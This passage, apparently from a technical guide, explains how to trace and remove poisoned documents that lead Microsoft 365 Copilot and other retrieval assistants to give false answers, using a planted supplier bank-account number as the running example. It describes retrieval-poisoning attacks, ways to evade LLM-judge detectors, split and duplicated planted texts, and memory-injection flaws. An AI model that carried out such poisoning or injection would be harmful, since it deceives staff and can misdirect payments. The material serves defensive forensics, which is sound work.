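For Copilot exchanges before 18 August 2025, a file's presence in the record is still good evidence that Copilot accessed it, but Copilot may also have accessed files that the record omits. It is unclear when the gap began. Missing names would also distort the frequency comparison. If the log had omitted the contractor's notice from 18 of the 24 wrong answers, the notice's ratio would have fallen from 240 to 60. If it had been omitted from all 24, the notice would not have appeared as a suspect.

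Under the default retention period, the last of these records expired in February 2026. The gap now matters mainly to organizations that keep logs longer or use them in court. But a false file from that time may still be in the index, and a new search can't identify everyone the file affected. If the mailbox copies of the answers survive, the investigator can search them for the false text.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record named the files Copilot had reviewed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one tester using one prompt.

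### Other gaps

Copilot's logs had other gaps before and after the one Korman found. The AccessedResources field was empty for meetings until Microsoft began filling it in March 2024, according to Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024). The log also doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off, according to an undated Microsoft guide.

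A later gap affected Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the log omitted four kinds of administrative action, including sharing an agent and changing its sign-in requirements. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October 2025, but in later tests two of the four were again logged unreliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

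This gap applies to changes to agents, not to the files they read. It would matter if the clerk had asked an agent instead of Copilot Chat, because someone could have changed that agent without leaving a record. The AgentName field shows whether an agent was involved. Datadog also notes that an agent open to anonymous users doesn't create the normal Copilot record for their questions.

An administrator can test for missing file names by repeating the "Project Bunny" check every month. The administrator puts an invented fact in a file and asks Copilot about it twice, the second time telling it not to cite anything. Both audit records should name the file after 24 hours, which is how long Datadog waited before treating an event as missing. If either record omits the file, the administrator should report the omission to Microsoft and note the date, so that later investigators know which records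 to distrust.

### Records from other assistants

Purview can also log exchanges with assistants from other companies. It records them as ConnectedAIAppInteraction if the customer has registered the assistant in its tenant, and as AIAppInteraction if not. Customers pay for these records by volume, even if they have an E5 license, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days.

The text of the exchanges is also available for some products. Microsoft lists ChatGPT Enterprise among the sources that eDiscovery can search, but the customer first needs a collection policy that captures the content. Retention policies can also cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Gemini.

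It is less clear whether these records show what the assistant retrieved. Microsoft says in general terms that audit records include the resources AI applications accessed, but its examples all come from Copilot. If the clerk used ChatGPT with its SharePoint connection, Purview might record the exchange without naming the contractor's notice. A customer can check whether the record names the source document by using the same invented fact it uses to test Copilot's log.

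Before buying any assistant, including those from Google, Anthropic and Amazon, a company should ask to see a real log entry for an answer based on its own files. The entry should identify each retrieved passage as well as the user and time. A list of connected sources would show only where the assistant could have searched, such as SharePoint.

An organization that builds its own assistant can record more than Copilot does. For each answer, the software can save the identifier, content hash and rank of every passage it gave to the model. The hash shows which version of the text the model received, so the investigator doesn't have to work it out from the file's history. At 200 bytes per passage, the example company's 400,000 daily passages would need about 80 megabytes a day.

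## Identifying which retrieved text caused the answer

The logs show that Copilot accessed the contractor's notice before it gave the clerk the false account number, and the frequency comparison makes the notice the main suspect. Neither proves that Copilot took the number from the notice, and other passages may contain the same false statement. To find the cause, the investigator has to change what the model reads and see whether the answer changes.

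### Replaying the question without one passage

Suppose the company runs its own assistant, which retrieves five passages for the clerk's question and saves their exact text. The investigator first replays the question with all five passages to confirm that the assistant gives the false number again. They then run five more tests, each leaving out a different passage. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they run each of the six tests 20 times. The results below are invented.

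| Passage removed | Runs with the false number, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Contractor's notice | 0 |
| Supplier's latest invoice | 20 |
| Staff handbook | 18 |
| Project minutes | 17 |
| Delivery schedule | 18 |

Only removing the notice makes the false number disappear, so the notice caused the answer. The false number is slightly more common without the invoice, which would make sense because the invoice gives the real number, but a difference of two runs could be chance. The six tests need 120 model calls.

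The investigator should replay the saved passages rather than run a new search. If the notice were left out of a new search, another file would take its place in the results, and that file might change the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists the difficulty of separating the effects of the search from the effects of the text among the main problems in tracing poisoned text.

A passage can also be necessary for a false answer without being false. If the minutes recorded that the supplier had changed its name, and the notice used only the new name, removing the minutes might stop the false answer. So someone still has to read the passages that the test identifies.

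### Two copies that hide each other

The test can fail when two passages contain the same false statement. Suppose a colleague pasted the false number into the payment checklist, and the search returns that checklist instead of the delivery schedule.

| Passages given to the model | Runs with the false number, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All five | 18 |
| All except the notice | 18 |
| All except the checklist | 17 |
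| All except the notice and the checklist | 0 |
| Notice alone | 20 |
| Checklist alone | 19 |
| Any other passage alone | 0 |

When two poisoned files supply the same number, removing either one barely changes the answer because the other still supplies it. An investigator who removed only one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the answer. Removing passages in pairs would reveal their effect, but five passages form ten pairs, and three copies would require removing three at a time. Testing every possible combination of ten passages would mean testing 1,024 combinations.

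Giving the model each passage alone, as RobustRAG does to protect answers, takes less computation. This requires five tests, one per passage, and finds every copy that can produce the false answer by itself. It misses a claim that someone has split between two files. For example, one file might say that the supplier has moved to a certain bank, and another might give an account number at that bank without naming the supplier. Neither produces the false answer alone, but removing either one stops it.

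The investigator should remove each passage in turn and test each one alone. Including the first replay with all five passages, that makes 11 tests, or 220 calls at 20 runs each. An attacker could still defeat both kinds of test by splitting the poisoned text in half and planting two copies of each half.

### RAGForensics

Replay covers only the passages in one saved search, but other copies of the poisoned text may rank lower. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RAGForensics that searches the index again and uses a language model as a judge. The investigator supplies the question and the wrong answer.

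1. The software searches the index with the question and takes the top five passages.
2. It shows the judge the question, the wrong answer and one passage. It asks whether the passage tries to induce that answer, "regardless of whether it is correct".
3. If the judge says yes, the software marks the passage as poisoned and leaves it out of later searches.
4. The software searches again and repeats the process until the judge has accepted five passages.

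If the notice and the checklist are among the first five passages, the next search returns the three accepted passages and two new ones. If the judge accepts both new passages, the process ends after seven different passages have been evaluated.

The researchers tested the method on the public datasets HotpotQA, Natural Questions (Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages) and MS MARCO (Bing searches paired with web pages). They planted five texts for each question and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. Two of the three attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG. Like Sharbat's file about the next chief executive, they put the expected question, or text optimized to match it, before a false passage. The third used a command instead of a false passage. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged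 at most 2.7 percent of the honest ones.

The team also tested two kinds of planted text meant to fool the judge. One kind claimed that it would lead to the correct answer, and the other contained both the correct answer and the false one. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7 percent of the planted texts.

Removing the flagged texts eliminated the attacker's answers on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but 6 to 12 percent of them remained on HotpotQA. After the removal, the assistant answered 80 to 84 percent of the questions correctly on MS MARCO, but only 40 to 56 percent on the other two datasets. The investigator should therefore check both that the false account number is gone and that the clerk now gets the real one.

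Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to between 96 and 100 percent by adding a correct text for each question. They put a special marker around the text and instructed the assistant to prefer marked passages. An attacker who learned the marker could add it to a false notice, so a company that copies this idea should strip the marker from every incoming file.

### Three scores in place of a judge

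The same research group later developed RAGOrigin (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*), which scores each text instead of asking a judge about it. The method is based on the idea that a poisoned text must both rank highly in the search and push the model toward the false answer.

The software first selects the texts to score. It ranks the retrieved texts by their similarity to the question, divides them into groups of five and gives the model one group at a time, starting with the most similar. It stops when half of the groups tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first group produces the false account number and the second doesn't, the software has ten texts to score.

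It then calculates three scores for each text:

- Similarity is how close the text's vector lies to the question's vector.
- Relevance is how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- Influence is how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

These scores have different scales, so the software expresses each one as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the texts under examination. The responsibility score is the mean of the three results. For three of the ten texts, the invented figures might look like this:

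| Text | Similarity | Relevance | Influence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's notice | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Supplier's invoice | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Staff handbook | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The invoice matches the question about as well as the notice does, but it doesn't help the model predict the false number. Account numbers should suit this method well, because a model has almost no chance of guessing one it hasn't read.

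Finally, a clustering program divides the texts into two groups by their scores and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the program forms two groups even when none of the texts is poisoned. The researchers therefore recommend first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check recognized 97 percent of such errors.

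The main tests of RAGOrigin covered nine attacks on five datasets, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. It wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the honest texts and missed fewer than 1 percent of the planted ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. RAGForensics took about as long and cost about as much.

A version that scored only the top five passages did much worse, missing as many as 80 percent of the planted texts in one attack. If all five passages are poisoned, splitting them into two groups will wrongly label some of them clean. This method therefore needs more than a log of the original search.

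### The two methods on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran RAGForensics on the attacks they used to test RAGOrigin. Five attacks planted a particular wrong answer, and four made the assistant refuse to answer, as Eve did by marking her memo confidential.

| Method and dataset | Wrong-answer attacks: planted texts missed | Wrong-answer attacks: honest texts flagged | Refusal attacks: planted texts missed | Refusal attacks: honest texts flagged |
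|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, Natural Questions | 0–1% | 4–5% | 61–80% | 0–2% |
| RAGOrigin, Natural Questions | 0% | 0–3% | 0% | 0–1% |
| RAGForensics, HotpotQA | 0–1% | 2–6% | 54–87% | 0–4% |
| RAGOrigin, HotpotQA | 0% | 1–2% | 0% | 0–3% |

When the attack causes an ordinary false answer, the two methods find nearly the same texts, and RAGOrigin wrongly flags fewer clean ones. They differ much more on refusal attacks. The researchers explain that commands in those planted texts mislead the model the other method uses as a judge, so it labels the texts as clean. RAGOrigin doesn't use a model's judgment to classify texts, so such commands have less effect on it.

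In the same paper, the researchers tested AttriBoT, a fast approximation of removing one passage at a time. AttriBoT missed 33 to 52 percent of the planted texts on Natural Questions, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on a single measure. Each question also had five planted texts, so removing one probably had little effect while the others remained, as with the notice and the checklist.

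Error rates may be higher on a company index than in these tests. The attackers in the tests wrote each planted text for one question, which raises its similarity and relevance scores. The contractor's notice is a plain business letter, so it might score no higher than a genuine invoice on either measure. RAGOrigin would then depend mainly on the influence score. Neither paper tested the methods on a company's own files, where many documents closely resemble one another.

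### Finding the exact words

Flagging a whole passage is too coarse if the contractor has changed one account number in a genuine supplier file. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, looks for the particular characters responsible. It uses the exact prompt saved when the assistant answered, and works as follows:

1. The software finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer. It masks the matching text and replays the question. If the false answer disappears, the search ends.
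2. Otherwise, the software masks up to five passages, one at a time, and chooses the one whose removal weakens the false answer most.
3. Within that passage, it masks up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases, again one at a time.
4. It cuts the most influential phrase in half up to six times, looking for the shortest text whose removal still stops the false answer.
5. If the false answer persists, the software leaves this text masked and starts again, for at most three rounds.

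These limits add up to roughly 30 replays a round, so a difficult case might take about 100. In the paper's example, an assistant calls Sydney the capital of Australia even though one of its three passages correctly names Canberra. The software traces the error to another passage, then to the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney", and finally to part of that sentence.

Keeping earlier text masked helps the software find hidden copies. Once it has masked the false number in the notice, it can find the same number in the checklist in the next round. Finding five copies might take more than three rounds, though.

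Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models. They scored methods by F1, which is 1 when the method selects exactly the planted characters and 0 when it selects none of them. RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored below 0.35, but they select whole passages by design, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether they found the right passage.

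To make the comparison fairer, the researchers adapted both older methods to pick out a short quotation. On four openly available models, the adapted versions scored between 0.28 and 0.82, while RAGCharacter scored between 0.77 and 0.98.

Even this comparison partly measures something simpler than causal tracing. The researchers scored text selected by matching the wrong answer within the passage. The replays produce a separate selection, which shows what the answer depended on. A good score is therefore partly evidence that searching the saved passages for the wrong answer works. An investigator can search for an account number this way without a model and use replay only to confirm the result.

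The scores also cover only wrong answers that matched a planted text. On MS MARCO, five of the six models gave other answers in 25 to 48 percent of cases, which the researchers couldn't trace to any planted answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer and gave a planted answer in 3 to 10 percent of cases on either dataset. RAGCharacter has little to trace when the model combines several sources into an answer that none of them contains.

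### Looking for an answer nobody has reported

The methods so far all start with a known wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which tries to find the attacker's answer before the assistant replies. It looks for tokens (words or parts of words) that strongly influence the model in several retrieved documents.

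The software measures how much each token affects the model's tendency to begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If *y* is that phrase, *x* is the text and *xᵢ* is the vector for one token, the calculation is:

influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇ log P(*y* | *x*)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to *xᵢ*

The gradient measures how much a small change in the token's vector would change the probability of the phrase. For each document, the software takes the five most influential tokens, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in at least three or four of the five documents, depending on the setting.

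The software then repeats the calculation, replacing "Yes, the answer is:" with each remaining phrase in turn. It raises an alert if the same influential tokens appear in enough documents.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against the PoisonedRAG attack on six small models, planting five poisoned documents per question and retrieving five documents for each answer. The most sensitive setting detected more than 90 percent of attacks on nearly all the models. A balanced setting detected more than 80 percent and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean searches, and a stricter one reduced false alarms to 8 percent. At the most sensitive setting, TRACE identified part of the attacker's answer in about 90 percent of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and in more than 70 percent on HotpotQA.

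The team compared TRACE with its own version of RAGForensics, using the same small models as judges. TRACE detected 95 to 100 percent of the attacks and took 1 to 9 seconds per question, while RAGForensics detected 85 to 99 percent and took 5 to 17 seconds. TRACE ran at its most sensitive setting, and the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates, so the results don't show which method would be more useful in practice.

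TRACE seems a poor fit for the clerk's question. It needs the same influential words to appear in at least three documents, but the contractor planted only one notice. The old invoices also repeat the supplier's real account number, so TRACE could flag the real number as an attack. When the researchers tested this problem on 17 questions that each had at least three honest passages supporting the correct answer, false alarms rose to 39 percent.

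Even at the ordinary false-alarm rate of 13 percent, using TRACE to check all 40,000 of the example company's daily questions would produce about 5,300 false alarms a day. TRACE makes more sense as a test for coordinated attacks on a small set of important questions.

### What each method requires

| Method | Wrong answer | Access to texts | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | Needed | Original passages | Repeated queries with chosen passages |
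| RAGForensics | Needed | Search across the whole index | Any capable judge model |
| RAGOrigin | Needed | Similarity ranking of the whole index | Repeated queries, plus word probabilities from a separate small model |
| RAGCharacter | Needed | Original passages and full prompt | Repeated queries with edited passages |
| TRACE | Not needed | Passages from the current search | Gradients from inside the model |

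A company with its own assistant can use any of these methods if it saves the right records, but TRACE also requires the company to run the model itself. The other methods work with a vendor-hosted model if the company's software controls the prompt.

Customers can't run any of these methods on Copilot as published, because Microsoft controls the search and the prompt. The same applies to ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, where OpenAI and Google have that control. Copilot's audit record also lists files, but not the passages the model read.

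The administrator can still examine those files outside Copilot. The quickest step is to search the versions that existed when the clerk asked the question for the false account number. Some false statements, such as a claim that a lease can end at short notice, have no distinctive wording to search for. For these, the administrator can split the files into passages and give each one to a separate, approved model with the judge's question from RAGForensics. Fifty files of 20 passages each would need 1,000 calls. At the highest false-alarm rate in the original tests, 2.7 percent, the judge would flag about 27 clean passages for someone to read.

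An administrator can use permissions as a rough way to hide one file at a time from Copilot itself. The administrator puts copies of five suspect files on five small sites, one per site, and creates six test accounts with Copilot licenses. One account can open all five sites, and each of the others can open a different four. The administrator asks the clerk's question from every account, in a new chat each time.

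If only the account without the notice avoids the false number, the notice is probably the cause. The test accounts must not have access to the original files, or Copilot could use those instead. Copilot may also rank the copies differently from the originals, so the test would be better at showing whether a file can cause the error than at reconstructing the clerk's conversation. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this proposed procedure.

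### Claims spread over many files

An attacker can make tracing harder by saving the false number in 20 files with different names and wording. Removing one file at a time would not reveal the cause, because the other copies would still supply the false number. Testing each file alone would still work for the copies retrieved in the original search. RAGForensics keeps searching until it finds enough unpoisoned passages, and its results stayed steady with up to 40 planted texts per question. RAGOrigin missed at most 3 percent of planted texts when there were between 5 and 50 per question.

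An attacker can also split a false claim between files. In one test, Zhang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that produced the false answer only together, and RAGOrigin missed at most 2 percent. RAGForensics checks one passage at a time, so it might accept both halves, because neither seems to support the wrong answer by itself. The paper gives no results for RAGForensics on these pairs.

Both methods also stop once they reach enough legitimate text for the question being traced. For example, the contractor's other copies might rank 30th for "Where do we send this supplier's payments?" but first for "What are the supplier's remittance details?" Tracing only the clerk's question could leave those copies in the index. The investigator should repeat the trace with several differently worded questions and search the whole index for the false account number.

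### Honest files that are out of date

Suppose the supplier really changed its bank last year and Copilot took the closed account from an old invoice. Removing the invoice would correct the answer, just as removing a poisoned file would. The judge in RAGForensics would probably flag the invoice, because it is instructed to ignore whether the text is true. RAGOrigin would probably give the invoice a high score for the same reasons it would give one to the contractor's notice.

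The checks for errors that occur without an attack would mistake the old invoice for an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged texts and asking again. If the wrong answer stays the same, the error didn't come from an attack. Removing the old invoice would change the answer, so this check would wrongly indicate an attack. RAGOrigin's check would also fail, because the model can't produce a supplier's old account number without reading it somewhere.

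These methods can show which text caused an answer, but not why someone wrote it. To find that out, the investigator has to check the author, the date and the official record. An invoice that was correct when the supplier sent it is an ordinary business record that the company may have to keep, but a notice that was already false when the contractor saved it needs a different response.

An attacker could also exploit the tracing process by reporting a correct answer as wrong. If the contractor complained that the supplier's real account number was false, the software would trace that number to the supplier register and might label the register as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend human review. The investigator should confirm with the supplier that the reported answer is wrong before starting a trace, and have someone read every flagged file before anyone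 removes it.

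## Containing and purging poisoned content

Once the supplier has confirmed that the account number in the contractor's notice is false, the company needs to stop the wrong answers within minutes and can then take a few days over the rest of the work. Deleting the notice can destroy evidence, and it leaves the number in the payment checklist, in people's chats and possibly in another vendor's index.

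### The order of work

1. Preserve a copy and the logs. The investigator downloads every version of the notice and puts a hold on the mailboxes that contain the Copilot conversations. A contractor who learns of the investigation could alter the file, and an embarrassed employee could delete a chat. The download takes minutes, and the slower log exports can run during the next steps.
2. Cut off access to the notice. The administrator removes everyone's permission to open it except the investigators'. Limiting the site to the project team would not be enough, because its 60 members could still get the false number from Copilot. The administrator can reverse this step if the notice turns out to be genuine.
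3. Stop the author's account or the route. The administrator blocks the contractor's sign-in and ends any open sessions, so that nobody can use the account to save the notice again under another name. If the text came through a guest link, a form or a connector, the administrator closes that instead. This step comes after the second because locking out the author doesn't stop Copilot from using the file.
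4. Delete the notice and its copies. With access cut off, this can wait until the investigator has finished searching for copies.
5. Request reindexing of the files that staff have corrected, so that Copilot's search picks up the new text.
6. Check that the false number no longer appears.
7. Tell those affected what happened, what they received and what the company has removed.

The last step is to send the full explanation, which requires a complete list of recipients. The company should send accounts payable a short warning and stop payments to the false account at the same time as the second step, since a clerk might pay an invoice that afternoon. People also have to clear their own chats and saved memories before the check in the sixth step.

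None of these messages should contain the false account number. Copilot can read employees' mail, so a warning that quotes the number would give Copilot another source for it. It is enough to write "Pay only to the account in the supplier register." The investigation report needs the number, so the report should be kept on a site that few people can open, under a label that Copilot's DLP policy blocks.

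### How fast each control works

Several controls could keep Copilot away from the notice in the second step. They differ in speed and in what they leave behind.

| Action | Time to take effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Remove permissions on the file | No published figure | Copies elsewhere; access for anyone still on the list |
| Apply a label that an existing DLP policy blocks | No published figure for one file; up to four hours for a change to the policy | Possibly a link to the file among the citations |
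| Turn on RCD for the site | Over a week if the site has more than 500,000 items | The file in the index; OneDrive copies; searches from within the site |
| Hide the item from search results | Immediate | The item returns after the next crawl |
| Delete the file | 42 seconds in a 2024 test | Recycle bin; copies kept under retention |
| Use priority cleanup to override a hold | Up to seven days to start and seven more to delete | Second-stage recycle bin; formal records |

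Removing permissions is the best first step, although there is little evidence of how quickly it takes effect. Microsoft lists immediate updates to access rights as an advantage of Copilot over its competitors, but gives no measurements. The administrator should therefore ask the clerk's question from an ordinary test account right after removing them, and repeat it until the false number stops appearing.

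RCD is slower because it changes a property of the whole site, and that change has to reach the search index. According to Microsoft, the delay depends on how many items the site holds and how many other sites are changing at the same time. An administrator who blocks 50 large sites at once could therefore delay the block on the one that holds the poisoned content. RCD is still useful when the investigator suspects that a site holds several poisoned files but doesn't yet know which ones they are.

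Colleagues can still read a file that has a quarantine label, so the label suits a doubtful file better than one proven false. Given the confidential-email fault of early 2026, the administrator should test the label before an emergency by applying it to a file that contains an invented fact.

A SharePoint administrator can also hide an item from search results immediately. Microsoft calls this "only a quick fix" because the item reappears after the next crawl, when the search software rescans the content, unless someone deletes it or changes its permissions. Microsoft describes this for SharePoint's classic and modern search results, and it is unclear whether it also hides the item from Copilot's search. Hiding the notice does no harm, but it isn't a substitute for removing the permissions.

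For the fifth step, SharePoint's library and site settings include a command that marks content for reindexing at the next crawl. This is mainly useful for the checklist and other files that stay in place with corrected text. Microsoft's *Delete items from the search index or from search results in SharePoint* describes a command that removes a single address from the index, but only for SharePoint Server, which companies run on their own machines. Copilot customers have no documented equivalent, so they have to change or delete the file and wait for the index to update.

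### Answers from a deleted file

The 42 seconds in the table come from the 2024 tests on Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had Eve save her false sales memo and later delete it, then timed how long the deleted text kept affecting Copilot's answers. In other runs, they kept the file but removed the text. They repeated both tests with a genuine document to see whether Copilot would reveal confidential text after its owner had removed it.

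| What the team removed | Still in answers for | Still in new documents for |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's whole file | 42 seconds | Not at all |
| The false text within Eve's file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| A whole genuine file | 164 seconds | Not at all |
| Text within a genuine file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |

During that time, Copilot's citation led to a "not found" page, so a reader couldn't open the file to see who had written it. In the printed dialogue, Copilot credits the false figures to Alice, but the dead link points to Eve's memo. An investigator who finds a dead link should look for the file in the site's recycle bin before assuming Copilot invented the source.

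According to the team, Copilot searches a stored copy of the documents and refreshes it periodically, because rebuilding it for every question would make answers too slow. They add that Copilot's final compliance check doesn't check whether the source still exists. The claim about periodic refreshes may not be quite right. If Copilot refreshed on a fixed cycle and the team deleted files at random moments, the delays should have ranged from almost nothing to a full cycle, but the paper reports a delay of 42.4 ± 2.1 seconds for Eve's deleted file. If 2.1 seconds is the normal spread of the results, they fit a steady processing delay better than a periodic refresh. It is unclear why the genuine documents lingered longer than Eve's.

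The paper is a preprint, and the heading of its section on deleted files still contains the note "NEEDS REWRITTEN", so the exact figures deserve some caution. Nobody seems to have published a retest of this or the study's other tests. When The Stack covered the study, it asked the company for comment but printed no reply. In the same article, Peter Garraghan of the AI security firm Mindgard said caching made the underlying problem worse.

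A delay of up to three minutes hardly matters once the administrator has cut off access, but it makes a test run immediately after a deletion unreliable, whether or not the deleted content still appears. A company can measure its own delay by saving a file that contains an invented fact, waiting until Copilot repeats it, deleting the file, and asking again in a new chat every minute.

The same study describes how Eve can benefit from deleting her own memo if she waits until Bob has saved the false figures in his report. Copilot keeps giving the false figures from Bob's report, and nothing in the current files leads back to Eve.

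### When a retention hold forbids deletion

Many companies keep files for a fixed period under a retention policy, or preserve them for a lawsuit with an eDiscovery hold. If someone deletes a file covered by either, SharePoint removes it from view but keeps a copy in the site's hidden Preservation Hold library.

Microsoft's *Override holds to clean up files for Copilot and reclaim storage* describes priority cleanup, a process for cases where a company must delete the file anyway. An administrator writes a query that identifies the files, such as the false account number combined with `ParentLink:PreservationHoldLibrary`, and runs a simulation. A second administrator checks the results, and whoever last edited the policy can't turn it on. If an eDiscovery hold covers a file, an eDiscovery administrator also has to approve. The files then go to the second-stage recycle bin, which only site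 administrators can open.

Some details could trip up an administrator in a hurry:

- Auditing must have been on for at least a day before the first policy runs.
- The policy's name appears to users as a label on the affected files, so a name such as "Contractor fraud" would give the investigation away. Only administrators and approvers can see the description.
- Priority cleanup can't delete files that the company has marked as records, or copies that are already in an eDiscovery review set.
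- An approver who wants to keep a file has to give it another retention label, so the company should decide in advance which one.

Sources conflict on whether priority cleanup can delete content protected by Preservation Lock, a setting that stops anyone from weakening a retention policy. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Priority Cleanup Expands to SharePoint and OneDrive* (2025) reports that priority cleanup ignores locked retention labels. Microsoft's guide now limits this for SharePoint and OneDrive to delete-only policies, but elsewhere lists even those as out of scope. A company that uses the lock should get a clear answer from Microsoft before it has to purge a poisoned document.

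A newer option deletes files without first sending them to the recycle bin. According to Microsoft's *Hard delete OneDrive and SharePoint files with priority cleanup workflow* (2026), the deleted files disappear from SharePoint search, Copilot and eDiscovery. The preview began in August 2026, and Microsoft plans to finish the general release by mid-January 2027.

A company should rarely use either option for poisoned files. The contractor's notice may be evidence of fraud, and destroying it during an investigation could hurt the company more than keeping it. Priority cleanup is also too slow for containment, because its two waiting periods alone can total two weeks. The goal is to keep the false number out of answers, which the company can do while keeping a copy that only investigators can open. It is unclear whether Copilot can use the Preservation Hold library when a site's own administrator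 asks a question, so the final check should include one of those administrators.

### Where the false number can survive

| Place | How to clear it |
|---|---|
| Earlier versions of a corrected file | Save copies as evidence, then delete the false versions so that nobody restores one |
| Recycle bins | Delete the file from both stages; otherwise someone can restore it for up to 93 days |
| Copies and attachments | Search all files and mail for the number, with and without spaces, because copies may have other names |
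| Another vendor's synchronized index | Start a full sync, or ask the vendor to remove the item, then test that assistant separately |
| A self-built index | Delete every stored passage from the file, and any saved answers that used it |
| Files uploaded to an agent | Ask the agent's owner to remove the upload, which is separate from the original |
| Copilot chat history | Have users delete the chats and start new ones, or delete the data centrally |
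| Assistant memory | Have each affected user check their saved memories |
| Documents written from a false answer | Correct them, tell their authors and request reindexing |

The user has to delete a file in SharePoint or OneDrive, not in Copilot. Copilot's list of recent files has a Delete option, but a forum answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026) explains that it often does nothing on work accounts, because the list contains only references to the files. Once the user deletes the file in SharePoint or OneDrive, it eventually drops off the list.

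Even deletion in the right place can fail. In January 2026, a fault could stop users from deleting Copilot Notebooks, which are collections of material that Copilot uses as sources. In *Copilot Notebooks deletion issues and upcoming fix* (2026), Microsoft promised a fix by the end of that month and warned that retention policies could also block the deletion of some Loop workspaces. The investigator should open the old location after every deletion and confirm that the item is gone.

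If the search index uses a synchronized copy of SharePoint content, cutting off access in SharePoint may have no effect for days. Microsoft warns that competing products may not apply a permission change until the next sync, or at all. If the company uses Gemini with a weekly full sync, the administrator should start a full sync manually or disconnect the source until one has run.

#### Passages without a file

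An ordinary programming mistake can leave poisoned passages in an organization's own index even after someone corrects the source file. Suppose the contractor put a false number in a genuine supplier file, which the software split into 12 passages, with the number in the eleventh. A colleague then restores the correct version, which is shorter and makes only nine passages. If the software overwrites passages one to nine and stops, the last three stay in the index, and there is no longer a source file containing the false number for anyone to find and delete.

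The software should therefore remove all of a document's old passages from the search before it adds new ones. To find orphaned passages, it can compare the source identifiers in the index with a list of existing files and their current versions, and look for passages without a match. The developers also need to check backups, because restoring the 9 March version of the index would bring the notice back. If the intake gate keeps a list of rejected content hashes, it can block an exact copy, but not one with even a small change, such as a different comma.

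#### Chat history and memory

In a long chat, Copilot can repeat the false number even after every file is clean, because it reads the earlier messages. Users can delete their own chats. An administrator can delete them centrally by creating an eDiscovery search, looking up its ID and sending a delete request through Graph, Microsoft's programming interface. According to Microsoft, the request deletes whatever the search returns. A search for the supplier's name alone would remove correct answers too, so the investigator should search for the false number and read the results before sending the request.

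Copilot's memory is easier to overlook. Copilot can save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations, so a clerk who told it to remember the supplier's new account number would keep getting the false one. Saved facts are listed under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories.

Attackers can also write to memory without the user's knowledge. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember those companies as trusted sources. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, and all came from real businesses promoting themselves. The method would work just as well for a false supplier notice, and Microsoft warns that hidden instructions in documents and emails can do the same. Microsoft has published Defender queries that look for links containing words such as "remember"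 and "trusted source". The queries cover a week by default and 30 days at most, and they would not find a memory that came from a document.

Resetting a stolen account doesn't clear its AI assistant's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a set of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot, apparently in the consumer version. When Copilot summarized a web page, the page could plant instructions in the memory Copilot kept for that user. According to Varonis, the instructions survived password changes, ended sessions and a newly enrolled device. Microsoft has fixed the flaws, but the usual recovery steps for a hacked account still don't include checking the assistant's memory.

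#### Files that the assistant wrote

The payment checklist is the simplest case of a document that repeats a poisoned answer. Ordinary errors spread the same way. *Will Microsoft 365 Copilot Errors and Hallucinations Eventually Corrupt the Microsoft Graph?* describes an answer about deleted email that named the wrong folder. The author had saved the answer as a Copilot page, which could become a source for later answers. The author knew the subject and spotted the mistake, but a clerk might not notice that a plausible account number is wrong.

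To find such documents, the investigator searches for the false number and checks the audit log for exchanges in which someone used the notice while drafting in Word. The log check is necessary when the falsehood has no fixed wording to search for.

An attack can also create a new file. In one of the ReLeak attacks, according to Antipov, Copilot saved a file in OneDrive or SharePoint containing a link with confidential data built into it. Deleting only the attacker's email would leave that file behind. After any injection by email, the investigator should list the files that appeared in the victim's OneDrive and SharePoint sites during the Copilot conversation and the following minutes, and preserve them without opening the links.

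### Eight days in March

The whole case of the contractor's notice might run as follows. The details are invented, except for the events already established from the logs.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
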